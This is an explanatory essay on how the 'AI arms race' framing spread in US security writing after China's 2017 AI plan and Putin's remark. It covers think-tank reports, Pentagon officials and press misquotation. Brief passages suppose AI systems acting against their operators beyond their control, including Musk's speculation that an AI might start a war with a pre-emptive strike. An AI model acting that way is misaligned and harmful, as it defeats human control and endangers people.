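# The AI arms-race frame in security writing after Putin's 2017 remark

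## Arms races, and how Washington talked about AI before September 2017

Since 2017, people who write about American security policy have argued over whether countries are in an "arms race" to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Some say the United States and China are in a contest that one of them will win, and that Washington should plan accordingly. Others agree that the two countries are competing but think "arms race" is the wrong name for it, and some of them think the name itself does harm.

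Much of the argument relies on two statements from the summer of 2017. On 20 July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and on 1 September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, cites the two in consecutive sentences of its introduction. But the phrase "AI arms race" appeared in print well before either statement, and its early users mostly meant it as a warning.

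### What a frame is

A frame is an established way of telling a story about a subject. By adopting one, a writer chooses which facts matter and who is in danger.

In July 2015 several thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on weapons that pick their own targets. The letter presented these weapons as everyone's problem: they would need no rare raw materials, any significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market. In August 2016 Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon, talked about the same weapons as something a rival would have and the United States would not. "Others are going to do it," he said, and he expected them to accept fewer constraints, which would leave America with "a fundamental disadvantage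 if we don't." Paul Scharre quoted Kendall alongside other officials who had made similar remarks in *Ground Robotics*, a set of conference slides.

Both accounts describe the same technology, but a reader who starts from the researchers' account will want an agreement that includes the rival, while one who starts from Kendall's will want to keep up with the rival.

The race frame is the habit of describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. The usual alternative is to describe shared risks, which threaten the developer of AI and its rivals alike, such as accidents, unintended escalation of wars, or AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop.

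### Arms races and some neighbouring ideas

In the strict sense, an arms race occurs when two or more rivals raise military spending or forces abnormally fast in response to each other. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that scholars disagree about thresholds (Michael Wallace proposed a numerical one in 1979) but that most look for growth well above normal. A state that modernises its forces with a particular competitor in mind is not necessarily in an arms race.

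The two standard cases of an arms race are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) traces the idea to the late nineteenth century, when Britain built powerful warships to keep its lead at sea and other European states built them to catch up. In the 1950s and 1960s the race was over nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and Americans periodically claimed to be falling behind. In both cases an observer could count battleships or missiles and say who was ahead, although Lewis adds that a count does not show whether a country can use its extra weapons effectively.

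During the Cold War, critics of the "military industrial complex" also came to use "arms race" to mean mindless competition, wasted money and a growing risk to humanity. A person who uses the phrase about AI may therefore be asking for a bigger budget or asking everyone to stop, and Lewis lists both uses.

A security dilemma is more general: the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Scharre takes the definition from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. For example, one country might automate its air defences because it fears a surprise attack. Its neighbour, seeing forces that react faster than its own, might then automate too. Neither wanted a contest, but both may end up less secure than before. This can happen without abnormal growth in either country's defence budget. Scharre also reports a correction by another political scientist,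 Charles Glaser, who argues that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter the rival from attacking. The problem is how the rival responds. Germany became interested in chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the result was more suffering for soldiers on both sides without much military advantage for either.

Competition is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. Having the larger fleet is zero-sum because only one country can have it, but prosperity is not, since a better medical test developed in one country can help patients in both. Arms races often turn out worse than zero-sum, although the image of a race suggests that one side wins. Two states can spend enormous sums and end up with the same military balance, leaving both poorer.

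Scharre considers AI a general-purpose technology, one that has uses in most industries, like electricity, the internal combustion engine or computer networks. Lewis calls it a software tool that is not easily made lethal. Scharre rejects the "arms race" label for AI but thinks nations may well be in a technology race, a competition to develop and adopt a technology across a whole economy, whether or not weapons are involved. He sees danger in falling behind, and points to the industrial revolution. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China six, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

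### Who was writing

Most of the writing at issue comes from researchers at think tanks, university centres and commissions who write on defence and foreign policy for the US government. Five institutions come up repeatedly:

- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that specialises in defence policy, and Scharre's employer.
- The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs is a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government.
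- New America is a Washington think tank whose subjects include technology policy.
- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a Washington think tank on international affairs.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, opened only in 2019. It studies the effects of progress in AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, as Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, describe its work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has funded it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

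A small circle of people moved between government and the think tanks. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, had been chief executive of CNAS and later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to SparkCognition Government Systems' *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work* (2022). Gregory Allen co-wrote the Belfer Center's 2017 report on AI, and that September East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students* quoted him as a CNAS researcher. So when several of these bodies use the same phrase, that is weak evidence that several people reached the same conclusion independently.

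### "AI arms race" as a warning

One early use of the arms-race frame concerned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would equal human intelligence in all respects, rather than China or weapons that pick targets. In a paper first written in December 2013 and revised until February 2016, Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute thought there was a decent chance that governments would build such AI first, and that hostility between them, "especially an AI arms race," would lead them to take more risks and make more errors of judgement (Tomasik 2013). He also suggested not publicising the idea too openly, in case talk of a race sped it up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2016) modelled a similar worry mathematically, with competing development teams in place of governments.

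The open letter of 2015 brought the phrase to a much larger audience. The letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and the organisers announced it on 28 July at an international AI conference. By mid-January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign to ban autonomous weapons.

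The signatories argued that autonomous weapons were feasible within years. If any major military power pushed ahead with them, they warned, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" and would end with such weapons as common as Kalashnikov rifles. They therefore argued for preventing that first move. As precedents, they cited the chemists and biologists who had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and the physicists who had backed the ones against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. They did not oppose all military AI, and said that it could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians.

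The argument's weak point is its assumption that nobody had started the race. Edward Geist challenged this a year later in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016), arguing that the race was under way and needed managing. He added that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons would miss them. He proposed that AI researchers watch weapons developments and begin "Track II" diplomacy, which means informal talks between experts who do not represent their governments.

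Researchers were not confident that countries could avoid an AI arms race. In early 2017 the Future of Life Institute (2017) interviewed some of them about its principle that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Bart Selman of Cornell agreed with the principle but said that whether countries can avoid such a race may be a much harder question than whether they should.

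### The Pentagon's question

Defense Department officials were meanwhile working from a different starting point. A few weeks after the letter, Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) argued that the American drive for technological superiority had fuelled the Cold War arms race, and that Pentagon officials were now intensifying that drive. Work was the most prominent of these officials.

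In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, given at a CNAS forum in December 2015, Work (2015) called for a third offset strategy, built on AI and on teams of people and machines. Pentagon planners use "offset strategy" to mean answering a stronger or more numerous opponent with better technology and new ways of using it. The United States had done this twice before, first with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with guided munitions from the 1970s. Work wanted a third offset because Russia and China were re-emerging as great powers and the American lead in precision-guided weapons was eroding. Quoting a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, he told the audience that "we're already in this competition whether we like it or not."

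Work expected any lead to be short, because commercial companies were driving progress in AI and everyone would be able to buy the results. He insisted that only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks that come too fast for people, such as incoming missiles. He also offered what he called a hypothesis, that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation because they do not trust their own people. He based it on Soviet plans for a fully automated strike system and a remark by Russia's chief of the general staff about robot units that could fight independently, which are weak evidence about Russia and even weaker evidence about China.

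On 2 May 2016, at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, Work asked the question that later writers quoted most. He asked what the United States should do if competitors "go to Terminators" (the killer robots of the films) while American machines still only helped humans, and if the Terminators turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad." Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma. It is one because, in Work's scenario, a country gives up human control to match the speed of its rival's machines, even though no one believes they decide well.

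Officials disagreed about how much control humans should keep over autonomous weapons. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American officer, spoke in 2016 of a "terminator conundrum." He was willing to look at laws against such weapons but was sure that "there will be violators," as the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'* reported. He still wanted humans to be responsible for decisions to inflict violence. Kendall worried that this would hobble American forces, and Breaking Defense contrasted his position with Work's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true. Seriously* gave Kendall's argument that against a faster automated enemy "the human checks could cost lives." As a reason for doubt, the article also cited friendly-fire deaths that happened when people trusted an automated system and stopped exercising judgement.

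These officials talked about more than rivalry. In May 2017, Work recommended the Pentagon's slow testing procedures as the way to make sure that machines do what their users expect "reliably and repeatedly," though many people deride those procedures as an obstacle to innovation (Breaking Defense, 2017).

### How common the phrase was

Two CSET studies give a rough measure of how often the press framed AI as a race. *Mainframes* covered more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) then searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It found a "Competition" frame, which presents AI development as a race between two or more actors, 1,702 times. In both studies the frame's share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before Putin's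 remark.

CSET's Competition frame is wider than the arms-race frame, since it includes races between companies. In the larger study, the researchers also searched for terms such as "arms race" close to a mention of AI, so a news story about the 2015 letter could count towards the Competition frame even though the signatories wanted to prevent a race. A separate "Killer Robots" frame peaked in the same year and was then almost as common. Arms-race vocabulary seems to have been current already in 2015, but the counts cannot show how many of the writers thought that the United States was in a race and had to win it.

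### The Belfer report of July 2017

Allen and Taniel Chan wrote their report for Jason Matheny, who directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Defense & Aerospace Report posted it on 18 July (*Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs*, 2017), two days before China published its AI plan, so Allen and Chan cannot have been responding to it. They drew lessons for AI policy from four earlier technologies that had transformed warfare (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech). The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* lists their three proposed goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing catastrophic risk.

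The document therefore addressed both rivals and shared risk, and the first press reports drew on different parts of it. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017) presented it as advice for dealing with adversaries, "namely China," by holding AI-themed war games at the Pentagon and investing more in the technology. The Washington Times (2017) opened its 23 August article, published nine days before Putin's remark, with robot assassins and driverless car bombs. The article also quoted the document's warning that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might pose "a potentially existential threat to humanity."

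## What Putin said and what China's plan said

Putin made his remark on 1 September 2017, nine days after the Washington Times article. It was the first day of the Russian school year, and he was in the Yaroslavl region, north-east of Moscow, for what TASS, the state news agency, called an "all-Russia open class."

### The lesson in Yaroslavl

The pupils in the room were attending a careers forum. Large Russian enterprises had sent people to help talented schoolchildren choose a profession, according to RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017). The enterprises included the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre. Other schools watched by satellite link. The lesson lasted 45 minutes and reached 16,000 schools and more than a million people, according to *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world*, a report by the Russian state-funded broadcaster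 RT.

In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), Putin said this was not the time or place to discuss international relations. He told the pupils that Russia had lasted more than a thousand years and that they would have to do better than earlier generations and "our competitors all over the world," adding, "I am not talking about enemies of every stripe." He said that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had better technology and administration, so Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty and improve people's lives. He wanted teenagers to go into science and engineering, and his argument relied partly on rivalry between countries, but not on war.

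The transcript ends before Putin discusses AI. English readers know his sentence from press reports, whose translations differ slightly. RT translates it as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The version in the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017) begins "the one who becomes the leader" and means the same.

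Journalists changed the meaning more when they paraphrased. Putin doesn't mention a country in either quotation, but GantNews, an American news site, reported that "the country that takes the lead" would rule. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* added that this country would be the "leader in military might." "Country" is a fair inference, because Putin went on to discuss what Russia would do if it led. None of the quotations include the military phrase, which may be a loose summary of what he said about drones.

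The Associated Press and RT between them reported four other things that Putin said about AI:

- It brings "colossal opportunities" and also threats that are hard to predict.
- It would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly.
- If Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already shares its nuclear technology.
- Drones will fight future wars, and a side that loses its drones to the other side's will have to surrender.

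Later accounts soon left out most of these remarks. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* opened with Putin giving pupils "tips on planetary domination." It quoted him calling AI the future of humankind, skipped his next sentence, about opportunities and threats, and went straight to his line about the ruler of the world. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, also opened with the remark. It included the threats but ended the quotation before Putin's comment on monopoly and his promise to share. Accounts usually left out his comment about drones too, although it was the most warlike thing he said about AI that day.

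Meyer (2017) gave a fuller account in Fortune within days, on 4 September, noting that "more excitable outlets" had wrongly reported Putin as saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* included the lines about monopoly and sharing that other accounts had left out. Meyer compared Putin's worry to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who feared that the first team to build a superintelligence would leave everyone else behind.

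The missing lines change the meaning of the remark, though perhaps less than Meyer suggests. The promise to share applied only if Russia led, and Putin had just told the pupils that other countries had better technology. A country that does not expect to win a monopoly has good reason to call monopolies undesirable. Russia's nuclear exports are also an ambiguous precedent, since it sells civilian reactors but keeps its weapons designs to itself. Putin did not say what the threats were, so he could have meant accidents and loss of control or simply hostile states.

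Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world makes better sense next to his sentence about monopoly. He seems to have been describing an outcome that he did not want anyone else to reach, and he offered to behave well if Russia reached it. He linked the two himself on 30 May 2019, when he said that if someone could have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world," according to TASS. He also spoke that day of a struggle for technological leadership. In his address to parliament in March 2018, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly (2018), he said that countries that failed to ride the technological wave would "be submerged and drown." Analysts who concluded that he saw AI as a contest were right, but they had much less reason to treat a talk to schoolchildren as the announcement of a Russian programme.

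### Where China's plan came from

The Chinese plan is far longer and more deliberate than Putin's remark. The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by the Chinese technology policy specialists Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, gave readers all of it in English by 1 August, a month before Putin spoke. Writers who later reduced the plan to "lead the world by 2030" did so with the full text available.

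Many accounts of the plan's origins begin in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the greatest Go player of the past decade. Two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment," according to Ding (2018), *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, referring to the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans and helped start the space race. The phrase suggests that some people close to the drafting saw AI partly as a contest with the United States.

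The match can be only part of the explanation, because Chinese officials had already begun to plan for AI and related technologies. Ding lists several earlier steps. In 2015 the government launched "Internet Plus," a policy for spreading digital technology through the economy, and later attached a three-year AI plan to it. In April 2016 three ministries issued a robotics plan, which aimed for China to make 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. It came only weeks after AlphaGo's victory, too soon for the match to have prompted it. A 2016 plan for emerging industries ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to its list of scientific megaprojects, which receive substantial funding, seven months after announcing the other fifteen. A month before the State Council published its plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion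 fund for the AI industry.

Ding concludes that the plan formalised a priority that was already widely known. An American who first heard of that priority in July 2017 could easily have mistaken it for a sudden challenge.

### The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council set three steps, with targets for output (in yuan) and for regulation.

| By | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and safety |
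|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms, with rules in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

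The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the time. Ding compared the 2020 target with a market-research firm's estimate for 2017 and found that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years. After that, each five-year target is about two and a half times the previous one. The State Council therefore expected the fastest growth in the years to 2020, when China was to draw level with the leading countries.

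These figures are a poor measure of national power. They count the gross output of companies, and Ding points out that the boundary between core and related industries is unclear. Some Chinese plans class smart cars, wearable devices and robots as related industries. Officials could get closer to 10 trillion yuan by classifying more products as AI.

### Rivalry, the army and the police

The plan best fits the race frame near the beginning, where it says that "AI has become a new focus of international competition." Without naming a rival, it says that the major developed countries are already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China must therefore "firmly seize the strategic initiative" and build a first-mover advantage.

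Robert Work had made much the same argument for the United States in December 2015. In both cases, officials cited other countries' efforts as the reason for their own. That resembles a security dilemma, although much of what the Chinese drafters wanted (talent, technical standards, a share of new industries) poses no direct threat to anyone's safety.

After its paragraph on competition, China's plan turns to economic growth, an ageing population and public services. Most of the tasks it sets are civilian, such as developing self-driving vehicles, smart fisheries, devices to monitor old people's health, and software to help courts read evidence.

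One of the plan's six groups of tasks deals with military-civilian integration, which means moving technology and people between civilian industry and the armed forces. Its single paragraph calls for regular communication between universities, companies and military industry, and for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment." ("Military deduction" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for war-gaming.) It also calls for military AI to be put to civilian use. Elsewhere, the plan lists national defence among the fields in which the State Council wanted AI to be widely used by 2025.

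The passage therefore contains evidence of military intent, stated briefly and plainly. But it includes no weapons programme or military budget, and nothing about how much control humans should keep over the use of force. It cannot show whether China was spending abnormally fast on military AI in response to the United States, as an arms race in the strict sense would require.

China's plan gave more detail on policing. It called for AI to detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough for the authorities to act on them, and described AI's role in keeping society stable as "irreplaceable". It also called for biometric identification, video analysis and platforms for criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. These uses pose a danger to people in China whichever country leads in AI, and describing AI as a race between two countries leaves no obvious place for that danger.

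### What China said it lacked

The drafters claimed some real strengths. China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents, they wrote, and led in voice and visual recognition. They then admitted to a gap with the developed countries. China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and was short of high-end chips, key equipment and software. Its supply of first-rate researchers was "far from meeting demand." (Ding's own index, which he offered as a first estimate, put Chinese capability at about half of American.)

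The State Council hoped to close the gap partly with foreign help. It encouraged Chinese companies to buy or invest in foreign firms, promised to bring leading scientists to China, invited foreign companies to open research centres there, and endorsed open-source software. Americans could take this as an invitation or as a plan to acquire their technology, and some of the policies support the second view.

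### The safety passages

The opening part of China's plan also warned that AI might disrupt employment, violate privacy, unsettle the law and create problems in international relations, though later summaries seldom mention these dangers. The plan called for AI's development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable."

The plan's practical measures come near the end. Developers would be accountable for their designs, and regulators would monitor an AI system from the design of its algorithms to its use. The State Council asked for test methods, a shared testing platform, and evaluations of a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why the system does what it does). Researchers who worry about losing control of AI ask for many of the same things.

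China's plan promised that the country would take an active part in the global governance of AI, study common international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision," and "jointly cope with global challenges." The plan does not explain "robot alienation." It could mean machines turning against their makers' purposes, which would be close to loss of control, or it could refer to what robots do to human society. The State Council set out to lead the world in AI, but in the same document it described some of the technology's dangers as common to all countries.

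The promise takes up part of one paragraph and has no deadline, responsible ministry or proposed forum. The drafters were concerned about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. They did not discuss accidents between armed forces or unintended escalation. "Safety" is also ambiguous, because Chinese uses one term, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the translators had to choose between them each time. When the State Council asks for controllable AI, it probably means both that engineers can control the machine and that the Party can control what the machine does to society.

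In a Belfer Center report published the same month, Allen and Chan had similar aims, wanting both American leadership and a lower risk of catastrophe. Neither they nor the State Council explained what a country should do when the two aims conflict, for example when a long safety test would let a rival get ahead.

### The translators' first reading

The translators published a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on 1 August, the same day as the translation. They agreed that the plan was ambitious, vague in places and still important, but disagreed about its purpose.

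Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, saw China's AI plan as a product of domestic planning. In his account, the leadership first identifies the main problem of a historical period, and officials then derive smaller problems from it and assign policies to each. The main problem at the time was the gap between people's material needs and the country's lagging productivity, and AI was the latest in a long line of technologies that were supposed to help. He thought the plan was "not a moonshot," because the American moon programme had one clear goal and the State Council had a long wish list. The plan said little about how to achieve the items on that list other than by spending money, and the drafters had included some phrases only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He accepted that the government would put real resources into the plan. But he thought it an error to see it merely as a "ploy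 for world domination," because military modernisation was one goal among many and the leadership was mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, city transport, and unaccountable officials.

Kania thought the Chinese leadership saw AI as a core part of international competition. She wrote that the plan's talk of innovation might come to nothing if it were only rhetoric, but she found a detailed agenda backed by sustained attention and significant funding. She thought China might lead the world in AI and could overtake the United States. She took the military paragraph more seriously than Creemers did, connecting it to a national strategy for sharing advances between civilian and military users and to the Chinese army's interest in "intelligentized" warfare, meaning warfare that AI pervades. She acknowledged that moving breakthroughs between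 civilian and military use would not be simple, and that China was weak in chips and original research.

Part of the disagreement is about emphasis, since a government can want better hospitals and a stronger army from the same research. The rest is about whether the plan was a workable programme, and its text partly supports each side. The State Council set dates, output targets and a chain of responsibility, with a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry the plan out, but it did not say how much it would spend.

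Triolo and Webster offered a third, bureaucratic explanation. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and had pushed for the plan in order to stay relevant, which would explain why the drafters tied AI to nearly every other science programme in the country. They doubted that government planners would lead Chinese AI, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best researchers. Those companies would probably make China one of the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, with or without a plan.

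They also questioned what it would mean for one country to lead. Many AI systems depend on local data, so a Chinese company with the world's best software for understanding Chinese could not simply sell the same service in other languages. They described the drafters' attention to law and ethics as "uncommonly foresighted" and urged the United States and the European Union to develop rules that reflected their own values.

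Early evidence about the plan's implementation gave some support to both Kania and Creemers. Ding reported that by March 2018 China's industry ministry had followed it with a three-year action plan, and had called in thirty leading companies to help set the plan's specific benchmarks for 2020. Investment funds set up by local governments and state-owned companies had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups, and over the previous two years their priorities had shifted towards AI and healthcare.

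## How the two texts became a race narrative in Washington

The translators of China's plan had been debating its purpose for a month when Putin spoke in Yaroslavl. News reports paired the plan with his remark within days, and by 2019 both Paul Scharre and the Congressional Research Service were using the pair to introduce the subject. Most of the journalists and analysts who quoted the two together left out the translators' debate.

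Americans were writing about AI rivalry with China before either text appeared. On 29 June 2017, three weeks before the State Council released its plan, WIRED's *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017) quoted Peter Singer of New America as saying that China had made AI a clear priority for its economy and military. The article also cited a White House finding that China had overtaken the United States around 2013 in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Writers could then add Putin's quotation and the State Council's deadline to this story.

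### September and October 2017

RT published its report on the lesson at 14:08 on 1 September. Its headline, "Whoever leads in AI will rule the world," appeared in quotation marks but was shorter than the sentence RT translated in the article. Firstpost's headline, *Country to lead the development of Artificial Intelligence will dominate the world*, changed "whoever" to a country and "rule" to "dominate."

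Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replied on Twitter on Monday 4 September in two posts, both printed by The Moscow Times. The first was about rivalry between countries. He named China, then Russia, then "soon all countries" with strong computer science, and said that national competition for AI superiority was in his opinion the most likely cause of a third world war. In the second he turned to loss of control, saying that an AI might start the war if it judged a pre-emptive strike to be its best chance of victory.

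The first post spread further than the second. Political Wire (2017), a digest of American political news, ran it that day beneath Putin's sentence and left out the second post. On 19 September, Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) also quoted the first post, in a complaint that killer robots and arms races attracted fear and often hyperbole.

In the same week, Pulse Nigeria's *‘The nation that rules in AI would be ruler of the world’* followed Putin's words with a mention of China's recently announced plan to lead in AI. The pairing therefore did not originate in Washington, or at least not only there.

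On 8 September, Simonite (2017) published *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race*, which opened with Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl. A footnote in CSET's *Mainframes* dates the article to 8 August, which cannot be right because the article's first sentence refers to the lesson "last Friday." An August date would make the headline look like evidence that the arms-race story had taken off without Putin.

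By 6 October the race narrative was complete. 13D Research's *China, Russia and the U.S. are running neck-and-neck* (2017) had "an AI military arms race" in its headline, and its opening paragraph combined the Belfer Center report, a Russian target of making 30 percent of military equipment robotic by 2025, China's plan "to dominate AI by 2030," and Putin's sentence. Gregory Allen was the featured expert. The State Council's stated goal for 2030 was for China to become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation, which is ambitious but vaguer than dominance.

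### What Schmidt forecast

On 1 November CNAS held a summit on AI and global security. Its keynote speaker was Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of an outside board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. Scharre interviewed him on stage. Garamone (2017) covered the talk for the Pentagon's news service the same day in *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says*.

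The transcript of the talk, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), contains two different statements. In the first, Schmidt said he had read China's strategy and found it simple. He said that, according to the Chinese government, China would draw level by 2020, five years later "they will be better than us," and by the end of the decade China would dominate the AI industries. Later writers often cite the talk as a prediction that China would overtake the United States by 2025.

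The summary is fair for the 2020 target but loose for the rest. For 2025, the State Council wanted China to lead the world in some AI technologies, and it did not compare China with the United States.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when someone in the audience asked whether America would still be dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue over that period but that China would catch up extremely quickly, so that by about 2022 the two might be "at the same level, possibly." He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then, and he gave no year for China pulling ahead.

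Reporters conflated the two. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented Schmidt's summary of the Chinese plan as his own prediction, although the article quoted his assumption about a five-year lead. The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) used the present tense. The Washington Examiner's *Google* attributed the ambition to "China's military," although Schmidt had been describing a plan from the civilian cabinet that covered hospitals and farming as well as defence. Schmidt was partly to blame, because he had introduced the plan with alarm, added "Trust me, these Chinese people are good," and never said he thought its timetable was too optimistic.

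The misreading began at the event itself, when a State Department official asked Schmidt about preventing an AI arms race and told him he had said China would be ahead by 2020. Schmidt did not correct the date, but he said that China's progress, though it concerned him, did not necessarily amount to an arms race. Defense One reported that he disliked the term partly because AI is not really a weapon.

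He did want the urgency that a race brings. He compared the moment to Sputnik, which led to NASA, and said the country could act from fear or from a position of leadership, adding, "I don't care how we get there." He wanted more federal money for basic research, which the Trump administration's 2018 budget request would have cut by $4.3 billion, according to Defense One. He also wanted foreign computer scientists, including Iranians, to be able to work in America. A listener could agree with both requests without believing that China would be ahead by 2025.

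### From the summit to the Pentagon

On 28 November CNAS published Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, a report on AI and China's future military power. Its title refers to an idea that *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* attributes to some Chinese scholars, who expected combat to become too fast for human decision-making. One of them, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, had written about AI changing the rules of war as early as March 2016. China's 2017 plan devoted only a paragraph to military-civilian integration, so Kania's report gave the race narrative material it had lacked by showing what people in and around the Chinese army were writing. But the same material could support a warning about shared risk, because a battle too fast for humans to follow would threaten China's commanders as well as America's.

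Two days later, Cohen (2017) reported for CNN in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* that Robert Work also saw a "Sputnik moment." On 4 December, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) opened by calling Schmidt's talk a wake-up call. It then said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025, but the State Council's date was 2030. Schmidt's summary is a likely source of the error.

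Much of this happened around CNAS, which hosted Schmidt, published Kania and posted the openings of the WIRED and CNN articles on its website.

Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, made the best-known official remark of the following year. "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race," he said on 9 April 2018 at a New America conference on the future of war, "but we're not yet in it" (Broadway, 2018, *DoD Official Highlights Need for AI in Future Warfare*). The next day the trade publication C4ISRNET reported this as a Pentagon official placing the United States outside the arms race, which makes the remark sound like a denial.

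Griffin's next sentence shows that it was a complaint. MIT Technology Review's *The US military desperately wants to weaponize AI* (2018) quotes him saying that America's adversaries understood the uses of machine learning very well and that it was time "we did as well." The conversation was about drones, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2018), a non-profit news organisation. Griffin doubted that human-directed defences could cope with 103 drones at once, let alone 1,000, and wanted more serious work on both attack and defence.

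Griffin's remark does not fit the strict sense of an arms race. If the United States had not joined, the race would have to be between China and Russia, and he was not suggesting that they were arming against each other. He seems to have meant that rivals were investing and America was not investing enough.

In October 2020 Will Roper, who ran the US Air Force's weapons buying, warned in a WIRED opinion piece of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China," as *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports. He closed the piece by calling it a "digital space race." The two metaphors suggest different contests, since the space race was a competition for achievement and prestige that ended with a Moon landing. Roper also wrote that safety and ethics would be a disproportionate challenge for the United States, and that America would take "the higher road." He asked for AI to be used safely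 but described safety mainly as a burden that only one competitor carries.

Griffin and Roper wanted the Pentagon to move faster. Work had made a similar case three years earlier without Putin's sentence or China's plan, so the race narrative gave officials a more familiar way to make an argument they already had. By 2021 two of its early proponents could press it from official positions, Schmidt as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Work as vice-chair. The commission's final report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, according to Transformer.

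### Critics began with Putin too

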